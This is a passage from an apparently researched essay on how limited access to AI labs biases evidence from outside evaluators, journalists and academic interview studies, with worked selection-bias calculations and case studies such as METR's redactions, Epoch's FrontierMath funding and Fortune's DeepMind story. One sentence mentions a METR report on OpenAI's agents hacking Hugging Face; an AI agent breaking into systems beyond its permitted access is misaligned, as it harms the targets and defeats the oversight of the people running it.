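An evaluator may also leave out criticism that no contract forbids. METR was unusually open about this in its pilot report. It wrote that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it chose to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a reporter might have found those most useful.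 METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the companies removed some interesting details without any note to readers.

The pilot still has some value. METR stood by its conclusions, and earlier contracts had required it to submit certain reports for approval. But a reporter should be careful about treating an evaluator's silence on a subject as evidence that there is no problem.

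Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that this would let labs learn from one another's safety methods and let outside scientists form their own views. It would also help people tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is hard if both only announce that a model is safe. She accepts that companies will redact some evidence and that evaluators have limited time. For example, METR's report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face explained METR's methods but did not include its prompts.

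Her argument helps explain why Anthropic's redactions in November were a serious loss. METR could still state its conclusions, but the public had much less information to judge whether they were right.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

An evaluator that depends on a lab for money has a reason to please it, whatever the contract allows. Companies have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which labs measure and charge for a model's use. METR also raises money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. This funding makes METR less likely to soften a report in exchange for free tokens, but only the company that made an unreleased model can give METR access to it.

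In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thought the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

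Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank can't make its regulator leave. The complaint about independence is harder to assess from outside. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that friendship doesn't stop it from finding fault, but outsiders can't tell whether it withheld other criticism out of politeness.

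Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty, and said in the same announcement that this was not how it should work, according to an article Stan links to. Accenture and Anthropic also sell a joint product to businesses that want to use Claude for software development, so Accenture earns more if its customers trust Claude.

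Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's fee, but the joint product still gives it a reason to avoid an embarrassing report. Readers at least know about both relationships and can take them into account.

### When Epoch AI could not name its funder

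In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to create it. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but its contract with Epoch initially prevented the institute from telling readers this.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time. Many people, including some of the mathematicians, learned of the connection only in January 2025, after a critic pointed it out in an online forum.

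Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied there that the contract had barred disclosure until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on being open with its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch withheld some solutions from OpenAI so it could check for an unfair advantage.

For about six weeks, anyone who described FrontierMath as an independent test did so without knowing about OpenAI's role, the fact most likely to make them hesitate. The mathematicians also could not choose whether to write problems for OpenAI. The secrecy doesn't prove that o3's score was misleading. The contract needed a term that allowed Epoch to name its funder and say who could see the problems. A right to disclose redactions would not have helped, because OpenAI had not removed anything from Epoch's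 results. Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly about funding and access from the start, and its FrontierMath pages now disclose OpenAI's role.

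## How restricted access distorts news reporting

Outside evaluators mostly examine models and safeguards, so a reporter who wants to know whether a lab's staff trust its safety work has to ask the staff, either through the communications team or without its knowledge. Both routes tend to lead to unrepresentative people. Staff reached through the communications team are usually more positive about the safety work than their colleagues, while those who talk without its knowledge are usually more critical.

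### Why approved interviews and leaks give opposite pictures

The share of worried people among the staff who speak to a reporter is:

worried share among speakers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In this formula, p is the true share of staff who are worried, a is the fraction of worried staff who speak, and b is the fraction of unworried staff who speak. If a and b are equal, the formula gives p, so the reporter gets an accurate picture.

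Imagine a lab with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are worried, so p is 0.3. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) The communications team prefers spokespeople who are happy with the company, so 2% of the worried staff and 10% of the others give approved interviews. That makes 6 worried speakers and 70 unworried ones:

6 / (6 + 70) ≈ 8%

Leaking is risky, and people who are content have little reason to try it. Suppose that 5% of the worried staff leak and only 0.5% of the others do. The reporter then hears from 15 worried people and, on average, 3.5 unworried ones:

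15 / (15 + 3.5) ≈ 81%

Readers would think that almost everyone at the lab was content if they read only the approved interviews, or that most of the staff were alarmed if they read only the leaks. This could happen even if every employee gave an honest opinion and the reporter quoted them all accurately.

More leaks wouldn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how much more likely worried staff are to leak than other staff, not on the number of sources. In this example, they are ten times as likely. If they were only three times as likely, the same 81% of sources being worried would mean that 59% of the lab's staff were worried. The reporter can't work out this ratio from her calls because she doesn't know how many people considered calling her and decided not to.

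Quoting both groups doesn't reliably help either. If she combined all her sources, 22% would be worried, which happens to be fairly close to the true share. But if the lab approved twice as many interviews, the figure would fall to 16%, even though nobody at the lab had changed their mind.

Real labs don't always fit this pattern. Several of Anthropic's senior safety staff voiced alarm under their own names in September 2026, and satisfied employees sometimes leak to defend a manager or embarrass another team. Still, a reporter can usually guess which way a group of sources leans and give more weight to anyone who says the opposite, such as a spokesperson who admits a problem or a leaker who says the company behaved well.

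### What silence proves

People sometimes take a lack of leaks as a sign that a lab has not, for example, skipped a safety test. Whether they are right depends on how many people would know about the skipped test and how willing they would be to tell the press.

Suppose that 50 people would know about the skipped test, and that each would tell a reporter with probability 0.02. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is:

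0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

Now suppose that the reporter began by thinking it equally likely that the lab had skipped the test and that it hadn't. If it hadn't, there is nothing to leak, so silence is certain (ignoring false alarms). After hearing nothing, she should put the probability of a skipped test at:

0.36 / (0.36 + 1) ≈ 27%

The staff's silence is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the lab has no problem. If only five people knew, their silence would lower the probability of a problem only to 47%. But if 50 people knew and each had a 20% chance of speaking, they would all stay silent only about once in 70,000 cases, so their silence would nearly rule the problem out.

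But colleagues rarely decide independently whether to speak, because they have signed similar contracts and heard about the same dismissals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a recent firing has frightened all 50 people into complete silence, and that otherwise each would speak with probability 0.4. The average probability of speaking is still 0.2, but if nobody speaks, there is now a 33% chance that the lab skipped the test. Without the shared fear, that chance would be almost zero.

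Staff silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when a company has just punished somebody. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, a reporter could have inferred less from a quiet month among its safety staff than from a quiet month before the dismissals.

### When several sources amount to one

Anonymous sources can also make a reporter too confident. Suppose she again starts at 50%, and that an employee is four times as likely to describe a skipped test if it happened than if it didn't. One source raises the probability to 80%, and three independent sources raise it to 98%. But if two of the three heard the story from the third, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 80%.

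WIRED's four sources on OpenAI's economists may have got their information from the same person, which can be hard for a reporter to discover. An anonymous source may refuse to say who told them, and asking one source about another risks exposing someone.

News organisations repeat one another too. In March 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the figure, that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion. Reuters repeated the number in *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026), but said that it could not verify the figure and that OpenAI had not immediately responded. Readers who saw the figure in both places still had only one source for it.

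A bigger confusion over OpenAI's revenue followed in late September, when several media reports put the figure at $70 billion, based on information given to investors. The Financial Times then obtained documents that OpenAI had shared with its backers, which put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

News outlets gave different explanations for why OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than previously reported. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) blamed a miscalculation by investors, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributed the higher figure to OpenAI. Mills' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) cited sources who said someone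 had raised the figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A month earlier, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) had reported that the two companies counted some of these sales differently.

Whoever made the adjustment, the September articles seem to have relied on the same information, so their number added little.

### How dependence on access can soften coverage

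A reporter who covers an AI lab every week needs its communications team to answer questions, arrange interviews and perhaps include her in early briefings. The company can give or withhold this access as it likes, so she risks losing it if she annoys the company.

Business journalists report this problem at other companies. For *Meet the press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18, and found that journalists often face negative consequences for articles that portray a company unfavourably. Almost 22% thought they would be very likely to lose access to the company's management after such an article, according to *Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate* (Roush, 2018).

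The survey went to 4,590 journalists, according to LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work*, so only about 10% replied. Journalists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The 22% figure also reflects what journalists expected, which may differ from how often companies actually cut them off. But a reporter who expects to lose access may soften an article even if the company would never have punished her.

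Some press officers admit to barring reporters. Carolyn Carlson, a former Associated Press reporter who taught communication at Kennesaw State University, surveyed 154 current and former members of an association of US government press officers. In *Carlson National Press Club Presentation* (Carlson, 2013), 40% said their staff could not talk to specific reporters because of problems with past stories, and 14% said the ban covered entire media outlets. Carlson later surveyed police press officers, more than half of whom barred some reporters or outlets, according to Poynter (2018).

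These answers are more convincing than reporters' complaints, because press officers have little reason to exaggerate their own bans. But they don't show that every ban was unfair, since a "problem" with a story could mean that it was embarrassing or that the reporter had invented a quotation.

A lab can distort coverage by choosing which reporters get interviews, even if no reporter changes what they write. Suppose ten reporters cover a lab and five of them ask difficult questions. If the lab grants interviews only to the other five, they will publish most of the articles that contain something new from its executives. *Mediated Access* (2015), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, quotes a freelancer who accused government agencies of this sort of "cherry-picking". She said they chose whom to talk to based on the coverage they expected.

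Shutting out a critical reporter may also backfire. She has little left to lose and must rely more on leaks, so her coverage may become harsher than the facts justify. Karen Hao still interviewed many OpenAI workers after the company withdrew its invitation. Editors also reward some of the reporting that companies punish. Journalists in the survey by Call and colleagues believed that their employers judged them mainly on the accuracy, timeliness and depth of their articles. They also considered holding companies to account one of their most important objectives.

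### When a company refuses to comment

Reporters normally ask a company for comment before publishing a story about it, partly as a courtesy and partly so that someone who knows the facts can correct mistakes. If the company refuses to comment, those mistakes are more likely to reach readers.

Steve Everly, a former reporter for the *Kansas City Star*, told the Union of Concerned Scientists that he had asked the US Environmental Protection Agency about its investigation of the carmaker Hyundai. He explained what he wanted to discuss and requested an interview with a particular person. About a day later the agency replied that it had nothing to say, and it later referred him to an old press release. When his article appeared, the agency complained to his editor that he had not consulted its experts.

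An AI lab may have a sensible reason to refuse to comment on a story it knows is wrong. Suppose a reporter asks about three claims, only one of which is false. If the lab denies that one and says nothing about the others, she will probably conclude that the others are true. The lab can avoid revealing this by refusing to comment on any of them. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a story is right, though readers may take it as an admission.

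Restricted access can let a false claim circulate for weeks before documents or other sources contradict it. By then, other articles may have repeated it.

### Fortune's investigation of Google DeepMind

Many of these problems can affect a single article. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, investigated Google DeepMind for Fortune in August 2026, just after Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former one, all of whom stayed anonymous. But much of the article rests on other evidence:

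| Claim | Evidence | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro was late | Google's public promise in May to release it the next month | The model was in testing |
| Google's models had fallen behind | Rankings by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm whose chief executive spoke on the record | Google needed to improve in coding and agents |
| Google had neglected coding | Unnamed engineers | Its teams were now focused on that work |
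| Power was moving from London to California | Unnamed engineers and the announced change of leadership | Denied |
| Hassabis was rarely seen | One engineer and the former employee | He was often in the London office |
| Staff were exhausted | Unnamed staff, one of whom described 60-hour weeks | AI was an intensely competitive field, and some researchers had publicly expressed excitement |
| Staff objected to the Pentagon deal | An open letter with more than 580 signatures, and critics who gave their names | Not reported |

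The claims about the late model and Google's ranking don't depend on the four employees' accounts. Readers can check whether Google released the model when it promised to, and Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings. The article reports three missed deadlines but identifies only two, one in June and one in mid-July.

The reason for the delay is harder to establish. Three engineers blamed it on Google's failure to give coding enough priority. Google's admission that it had to improve in coding supports their account, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. But that weakness may not have caused the delay. Internal schedules or test results might show whether it did, but Nolan cites neither.

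The three engineers who thought that power was shifting to California had all seen the same announcement and were partly interpreting it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate observations would be. One added that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, which an organisation chart could confirm. Public facts partly support the engineers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of the lab, works in California and reports directly to Google's chief executive. However, Google said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

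An engineer said Hassabis had never been seen walking around the area where people work on Gemini. A Google spokesperson replied that he was frequently in the London office, but both statements can be true.

All four employees said that morale had suffered. Their agreement is good evidence that some of the staff were unhappy, but not that most were. Under the leak rates in the invented example, all four sources would be worried 43% of the time even if only 30% of the staff were. The departures of well-known researchers such as John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, are some independent evidence of low morale, but money and shares also drew people away, as the employees themselves said.

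Nolan numbered the engineers, so careful readers can see that the same one supplied the detailed account of the coding mistake, the 60-hour weeks and the remark about never seeing Hassabis. If that engineer had an unusual view of the lab, several of the most memorable passages would be less reliable. Nolan also put most of the criticisms to Google and printed its answers, which shows where the two sides disagree.

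### What surveys of government scientists and reporters found

Government science provides better evidence than AI labs on how often employers block or monitor interviews, because it has many researchers, and unions and journalists' groups have surveyed both researchers and reporters. There are no comparable figures for AI labs.

*The Big Chill* (2013) reports a large online survey of Canadian government scientists. PIPSC, a union that represents them, hired a research firm to conduct it. In 2007 Canada's environment department had introduced a policy requiring its communications staff to coordinate all media interviews with scientists, and other departments copied it. The union wanted to know how much this affected its members.

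In the United States, Carlson surveyed reporters who covered federal agencies. Her team collected 775 email addresses, according to Kennesaw State University's *Dr. Carlson Authors Study for Society of Professional Journalists* (2012). She also worked on a survey of science writers for a Union of Concerned Scientists project. *Mediated Access* (Bailin, Carlson and colleagues, 2015) reports the full results of that survey. The National Association of Science Writers' *NASW survey finds that many journalists continue to face hurdles* describes a smaller survey conducted some years later.

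| People surveyed | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian federal scientists, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 | 26% | 90% did not feel free to speak to the media |
| Reporters covering US federal agencies, 2012 | 775 | 146 | 19% | About 85% had press officers monitor interviews at least some of the time |
| US science writers, 2015 | 1,667 | 254 | 15% | 58% had press officers monitor interviews at least some of the time |
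| US science journalists, later survey | More than 2,000 members, including press officers | 82 | Unknown | A press officer sat in on about half of the interviews |

The Canadian figure of 90% comes from a question about whether scientists could speak "freely and without constraints" about their work. Someone who only had to notify the press office first could truthfully answer no. When asked something more concrete, 37% said that managers or press officers had stopped them from answering a question from the public or media in the previous five years. That is still a large share, but the difference suggests that many scientists felt restricted without remembering a particular refusal.

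The survey also asked scientists to imagine a decision by their department that could harm public health, safety or the environment, a situation closer to that of a worried AI researcher. Of those who answered, 86% did not think they could share their concerns with the public or the media without fear of punishment.

PIPSC had an interest in the result because it was campaigning against the restrictions, and its angriest members may have been the most likely to reply. The union's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points measures only chance variation, not the effect of nearly three-quarters of the scientists not replying. But 61% of those who did reply thought the government should usually share its findings, with restrictions in certain cases.

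One scientist described how slow approval could make news less accurate. After an undersea earthquake, reporters might call a government expert who had to wait for permission to speak, so they would then call someone outside the government who was probably less well informed. Similarly, a reporter who can't reach a lab's engineers may turn to an academic who has never used the lab's system.

Canada also provides some evidence that relaxing the rules helps, though only partly. After the 2015 election, a new government relaxed its communications policy, and the scientists' union, PIPSC, negotiated agreements that recognized their right to speak about their work. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reported that the share of scientists who said they could not speak freely had fallen from 90% to 53% by 2017. The union's president complained that the government had changed its policy "but nobody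 seemed to know about it".

The problem has apparently continued. PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada's future*, which draws on surveys up to 2024, concludes that scientists often fail to use their right to speak because they are unaware of it, not because they are afraid. It also reports that 13% of scientists said managers had asked them to alter or leave out findings for non-scientific reasons. That share had fallen from 22% in 2013 to 13% in 2017, so progress seems to have stopped.

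The American surveys also had some positive results. Among the science writers, 46% said that press officers had prevented them from interviewing staff promptly at least some of the time, but 64% had a positive working relationship with press officers. Those who sought information in an emergency usually got it before their deadline. About a third could interview experts without involving the press office all or most of the time, compared with 15% of the reporters covering federal agencies. Bailin and colleagues suggested that science writers were better at building relationships with experts. The samples are small, however. Of the 254 people who took part, only about 160 answered the questions about approval and blocked interviews.

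Monitoring doesn't always change what people say. One science writer, whose local hospital always had a marketing representative on the line, did not think this had changed sources' answers, but added, "I'll never really know". Others had more direct evidence that it had. For example, press officers at some agencies cut researchers off mid-sentence.

Applying these percentages to AI labs would be a mistake. Government scientists work for the public, and reporters can use access-to-information laws to demand their documents, but reporters have no such right against a private company. Lab employees may also have valuable equity and strict confidentiality agreements, which would tend to make them more cautious. But some criticize their employers on social media under their own names.

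The practices apply to AI labs better than the numbers do, because press officers at labs use much the same methods for similar reasons. The Canadian follow-ups suggest that a lab that drops a restriction should tell its staff repeatedly, or many will act as if it still applies.

A written policy may also differ from what happens in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention an A for its media policy, but a reporter said press officers monitored almost all interviews there. The National Institutes of Health got only a C, yet a reporter who regularly covered it said it usually let scientists talk unmonitored. These accounts are anecdotal, but they are a reason not to judge an AI lab solely by its published policy.

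### How editors, documents and rival sources correct errors

Journalists know that their sources are selective, and they have ways to compensate. An editor can ask how each anonymous source knows something, and may discover that they all heard it at the same meeting. A reporter can also look for people with different interests, such as investors, former employees and staff at competing labs. Someone at a competing lab may want to make the lab being covered look bad, but may also know enough to recognize an impossible technical claim.

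Documents are often more reliable than sources' accounts. The investor papers that the Financial Times obtained corrected a $20 billion error within about two weeks. In 2024, leaked contracts and signatures let Vox challenge OpenAI's account of its exit agreements without relying on anyone's memory. Lawsuits can also force companies to produce records that press officers would not release. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made public emails that the company's founders had written in 2015, but only years later.

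It also helps to compare approved interviews with leaks, because a reporter can then tell readers that the truth probably lies between the two. But in the invented lab that range runs from 8% to 81%, which is too wide to show how most employees feel.

These methods work best for claims that reporters can check against records, such as a revenue figure, a contract term or a release date. They are less useful for claims about morale or an executive's motives, which reporters may only be able to check against what other people say. They also don't help when reporters avoid a story because access is too difficult. One freelance journalist told the National Association of Science Writers that interviews involving federal agencies had become such a headache that "I avoid assignments that I can tell will require such an interview".

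## How restricted access weakens interviews and surveys of lab staff

Academics who study lab employees' views depend on much the same people as reporters do. Unlike most reporters on a deadline, they can ask everybody the same questions and publish how many people refused. But readers tend to trust a percentage in a paper more than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper, so a biased sample may mislead them more.

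### How academics reach lab employees

An academic could ask a lab's communications team to arrange interviews, but the team would then choose who took part. Most academics instead approach staff directly, by finding names on published papers, meeting people at conferences and asking friends for introductions. These methods tend to miss employees who don't publish, and introductions often lead to people who agree with one another.

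A media policy may stop an employee from replying to an academic's email. It can be hard to tell whether the policy applies, because companies write these rules mainly with journalists in mind, but newspapers also report on academic papers. Asking the communications team would reveal that the employee is thinking of talking, so it is easier to ignore the email. Similarly, one insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking.

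Confidentiality agreements cover what lab staff tell outside researchers as well as what they tell the press. An agreement rarely stops someone at a lab from saying that AI will soon automate much of their job, but it can stop them from revealing the internal test result that convinced them. The interviewer for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) promised not to ask for specific details of anyone's current work. This made it safer to take part but ruled out some of the best evidence.

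Employees may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls hearing that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch runs AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, so he is not neutral. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dispute may hesitate to answer an outsider's questions.

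### What Field, Douglas and Krueger did

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether AI would automate AI research and what might follow. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, and progress becomes extremely fast. Lab staff's views on this subject are especially valuable because they see new models months before the public.

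The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, or 14%. Seven worked at frontier labs and four others used to. The rest were nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. All 11 current and former lab employees were research scientists, so readers can't learn much from the study about the views of engineers or policy staff.

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight more through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the work. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which is a sensible way to find dissenters but can reach only those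 the participants know.

The interviews took place by video in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. At the start, the interviewer read a script telling participants that they could skip any question, were speaking for themselves and not necessarily for their employer, and had 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers. The team then removed names and described employers only in general terms.

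Participants could also review their quotations before publication. A newspaper might refuse this condition, but it is easier to justify here because participants could lose their jobs over what they say. However, they may remove their most revealing remarks, and Field and colleagues don't report how many asked for changes.

They also don't report why the other 157 people didn't take part, how many of them worked at labs, or whether any participant had a company's permission. Press rules may have kept some people away, but others may have been too busy to reply. In the surveys described earlier, only about 10% of the financial journalists and 15% of the science writers replied, even though they weren't subject to any AI lab's media policy.

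In their limitations section, Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random and that opinions may have changed since the interviews. They add that one person developed the categories for the answers, so they could not measure whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. They make no definitive claims about a consensus among AI researchers. They do not discuss in this section the people who declined or never replied.

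### How much the missing answers could change the result

Of the 25 participants, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is 80% of those interviewed, but the share among all 182 invited researchers could be very different. If none of the other 157 agreed, it would be:

20 / 182 ≈ 11%

If all of them agreed, it would be:

(20 + 157) / 182 = 177 / 182 ≈ 97%

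These bounds require no assumptions about the people who didn't take part. The gap of 86 percentage points between them is the share of invited people whose views are missing. Interviewing another 25 people from the list would have narrowed the range by only 14 points.

The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme. A reader who assumed that between 50% and 90% of the missing people would have agreed could narrow the range to between 54% and 89%, but most of that precision would come from the assumption rather than the interviews.

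Even the wide range describes only the people on the invitation list. The team had looked for researchers who had written about self-improving AI or worked on related methods, so replies from all of them still wouldn't show what a typical AI researcher thought. It's also impossible to calculate bounds for the lab employees on the list without knowing how many there were.

Press rules probably did less harm to answers about the dangers of automated research than they would to answers on many other topics. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed the July 2026 letter in which lab employees asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Participants who called automated research dangerous in 2025 were therefore expressing a worry that some of their employers would soon endorse. A question about a skipped safety test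 would have been much riskier to answer.

### Why arguments survive a small sample better than percentages

An argument can be useful even if only one person makes it, because readers can weigh it without knowing how many of the 182 would agree. One former lab researcher in the study suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A startup founder argued that labs have to raise so much money each year that holding a model back is expensive.

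A small study can still miss an argument. Suppose that 10% of lab staff would raise a particular point, and that a researcher interviews seven of them at random. The probability that nobody raises it is:

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

If 30% of people would raise a point, the probability falls to 8%. But these figures assume that people with unusual views are as willing to talk as everyone else. If the point depends on a secret test result, a confidentiality agreement could keep it out of every interview, however many the researcher conducts.

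The numbers in such a study also depend on how the researchers sort the answers. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected labs to increasingly reserve advanced models for internal use. But in the main text, they report that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected labs to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use. The larger figure may include people with mixed views.

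The wording can also become stronger as a finding spreads. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures to fixed limits on AI. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency, and in his later essay Field writes that they "universally agreed" on the need for more visibility. All three statements can be true, because someone can want transparency without preferring it to limits. But a reader who sees only the last one may overestimate how many participants preferred transparency to limits.

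Selection bias is a bigger problem for the study's comparison between labs and universities. Most of the current lab staff interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Lab staff also said that their employers encouraged discussion of the subject, and one had been impressed by how openly leaders talked about it. If contented employees feel freer to give interviews, researchers would get these answers even if other employees felt ignored. The four former employees had mixed views about the path, but they are too few to show whether the current staff were unusual.

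### Other studies of lab insiders

Two smaller interview studies covered similar topics. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, who described their daily work and predicted which parts AI would take over. Three of them worked at large industry labs or had recently left one. Forethought asked five current or former employees what would happen if a lab gained 30 digital copies of each worker, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The employees estimated that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

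AIWI has surveyed lab staff about whistleblowing. Koch described the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI has since worked with Coventry University on a further survey, open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI.

| Study | Lab insiders who took part | Recruitment | Company permission |
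|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 7 current and 4 former staff, among 25 participants | Papers, workshops, contacts and recommendations | Not mentioned |
| Owen | 3 current or recent staff of large labs, among 8 participants | Papers, contacts and referrals | Not mentioned |
| Forethought | 5 current or former staff | The researchers' own contacts | Not mentioned, though the interviewer avoided sensitive details |
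| AIWI's first survey | Koch gave percentages but no total | A separate link for each company, and a public call | Not mentioned |
| AIWI and Coventry's survey | Open to staff at six labs | A public web page and other routes | Not mentioned, though AIWI advises staff to use a personal device |

Employers who gave participants permission might have influenced who took part or what they said. Participants without permission may have avoided subjects that could get them into trouble. A study could at least ask participants privately whether they had sought permission and publish how many had.

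Forethought called its five interviewees a "small and biased sample". It thought they best represented researchers who expected fairly rapid progress over the next decade. The interviews also took place a year before the report was published, which is a long time in a field where models improve quickly.

In AIWI's first survey, 55% of respondents didn't know about whistleblowing policies that their companies said existed, and over 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The first result shows why it helps to question staff as well as companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies could state that they had a policy or choose "prefer not to answer", but their answers couldn't show whether employees had heard of it. But AIWI's percentages are hard to interpret without the number of respondents, and people interested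 in whistleblowing may have been more likely to see or answer the survey.

Anonymous surveys may also be open to anyone with the link. To filter out impostors, AIWI and Coventry ask about details that only lab staff should know. AIWI also looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the survey. It promises "no metadata collection" but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an employee afraid of being identified would want a clearer explanation.

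In October 2026, Mousicos reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The headline overstates the result, because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of a few frontier labs. The survey is some evidence that fear silences people even among colleagues, but it does not show that 82% of OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff are hiding safety concerns.

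A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong people. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 AI researchers and suggested that they were not especially worried about that threat. This doesn't contradict the alarm among the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, because the two studies reached different groups and Field and colleagues asked directly about the risks of automated research.

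### Former staff, documents and company-wide surveys

Researchers can avoid labs' media policies by interviewing former employees, though they may still have confidentiality agreements or shares in the company, and their knowledge goes out of date. People who resigned in protest may be more critical than those who left for a better salary. A study that included both groups and reported when each person left would let readers see whether these differences affected the answers.

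Researchers can read an organisation's rules in its documents, but they have to ask staff what they believe about those rules. Koch said that employees at one organisation still seemed unsure whether they could take a concern to the board. The written policy could settle that question, but it wouldn't show that employees were unsure. Documents are also less useful for studying private opinions, since few people write down that they distrust their employer.

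Anonymity makes people more willing to talk, but the method of contact can still expose them. Field and colleagues interviewed participants who included staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They recorded the interviews on Google Meet and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to sort the anonymized transcripts. There is no sign that Google or Anthropic looked at the interviews. Still, an employee with something sensitive to say would probably prefer an academic who used services from companies outside the study. AIWI, for example, offers interviews on an encrypted service from Proton, a Swiss company.

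The most informative option would be a survey of a lab's whole staff, run by an independent organisation with the company's permission. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 employees answered and that 240 of them were worried about safety. Without any assumptions about the other 200, the true share of worried staff would lie between 24% and 44%, which is far more useful than a range from 11% to 97%. The company's permission would also mean that staff didn't have to wonder whether taking part broke a media policy.

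However, employees may give reassuring answers if they doubt that a survey is independent. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm where employees rated their workplace in a survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee rated a subject favourably and later voiced a substantial concern about it. An AI lab's staff might behave differently, but a high survey score evidently doesn't prove that employees are content.

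The company could also influence the questions or block publication, because the survey would need its permission. The organisation running the survey would therefore need the same kind of contractual freedom as an outside evaluator. It should also publish the questions and response rate, because METR has criticized Anthropic for basing a safety argument partly on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

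Field proposes that CAISI, a US government centre for AI, should regularly hold anonymized interviews with researchers at the leading labs. Repeating the same questions could reveal changes of opinion that a single study would miss. But staff would need to trust the government, and in AIWI's first survey, no respondent was confident that officials would understand their concerns or act on them.

### Using a coin toss to protect an answer

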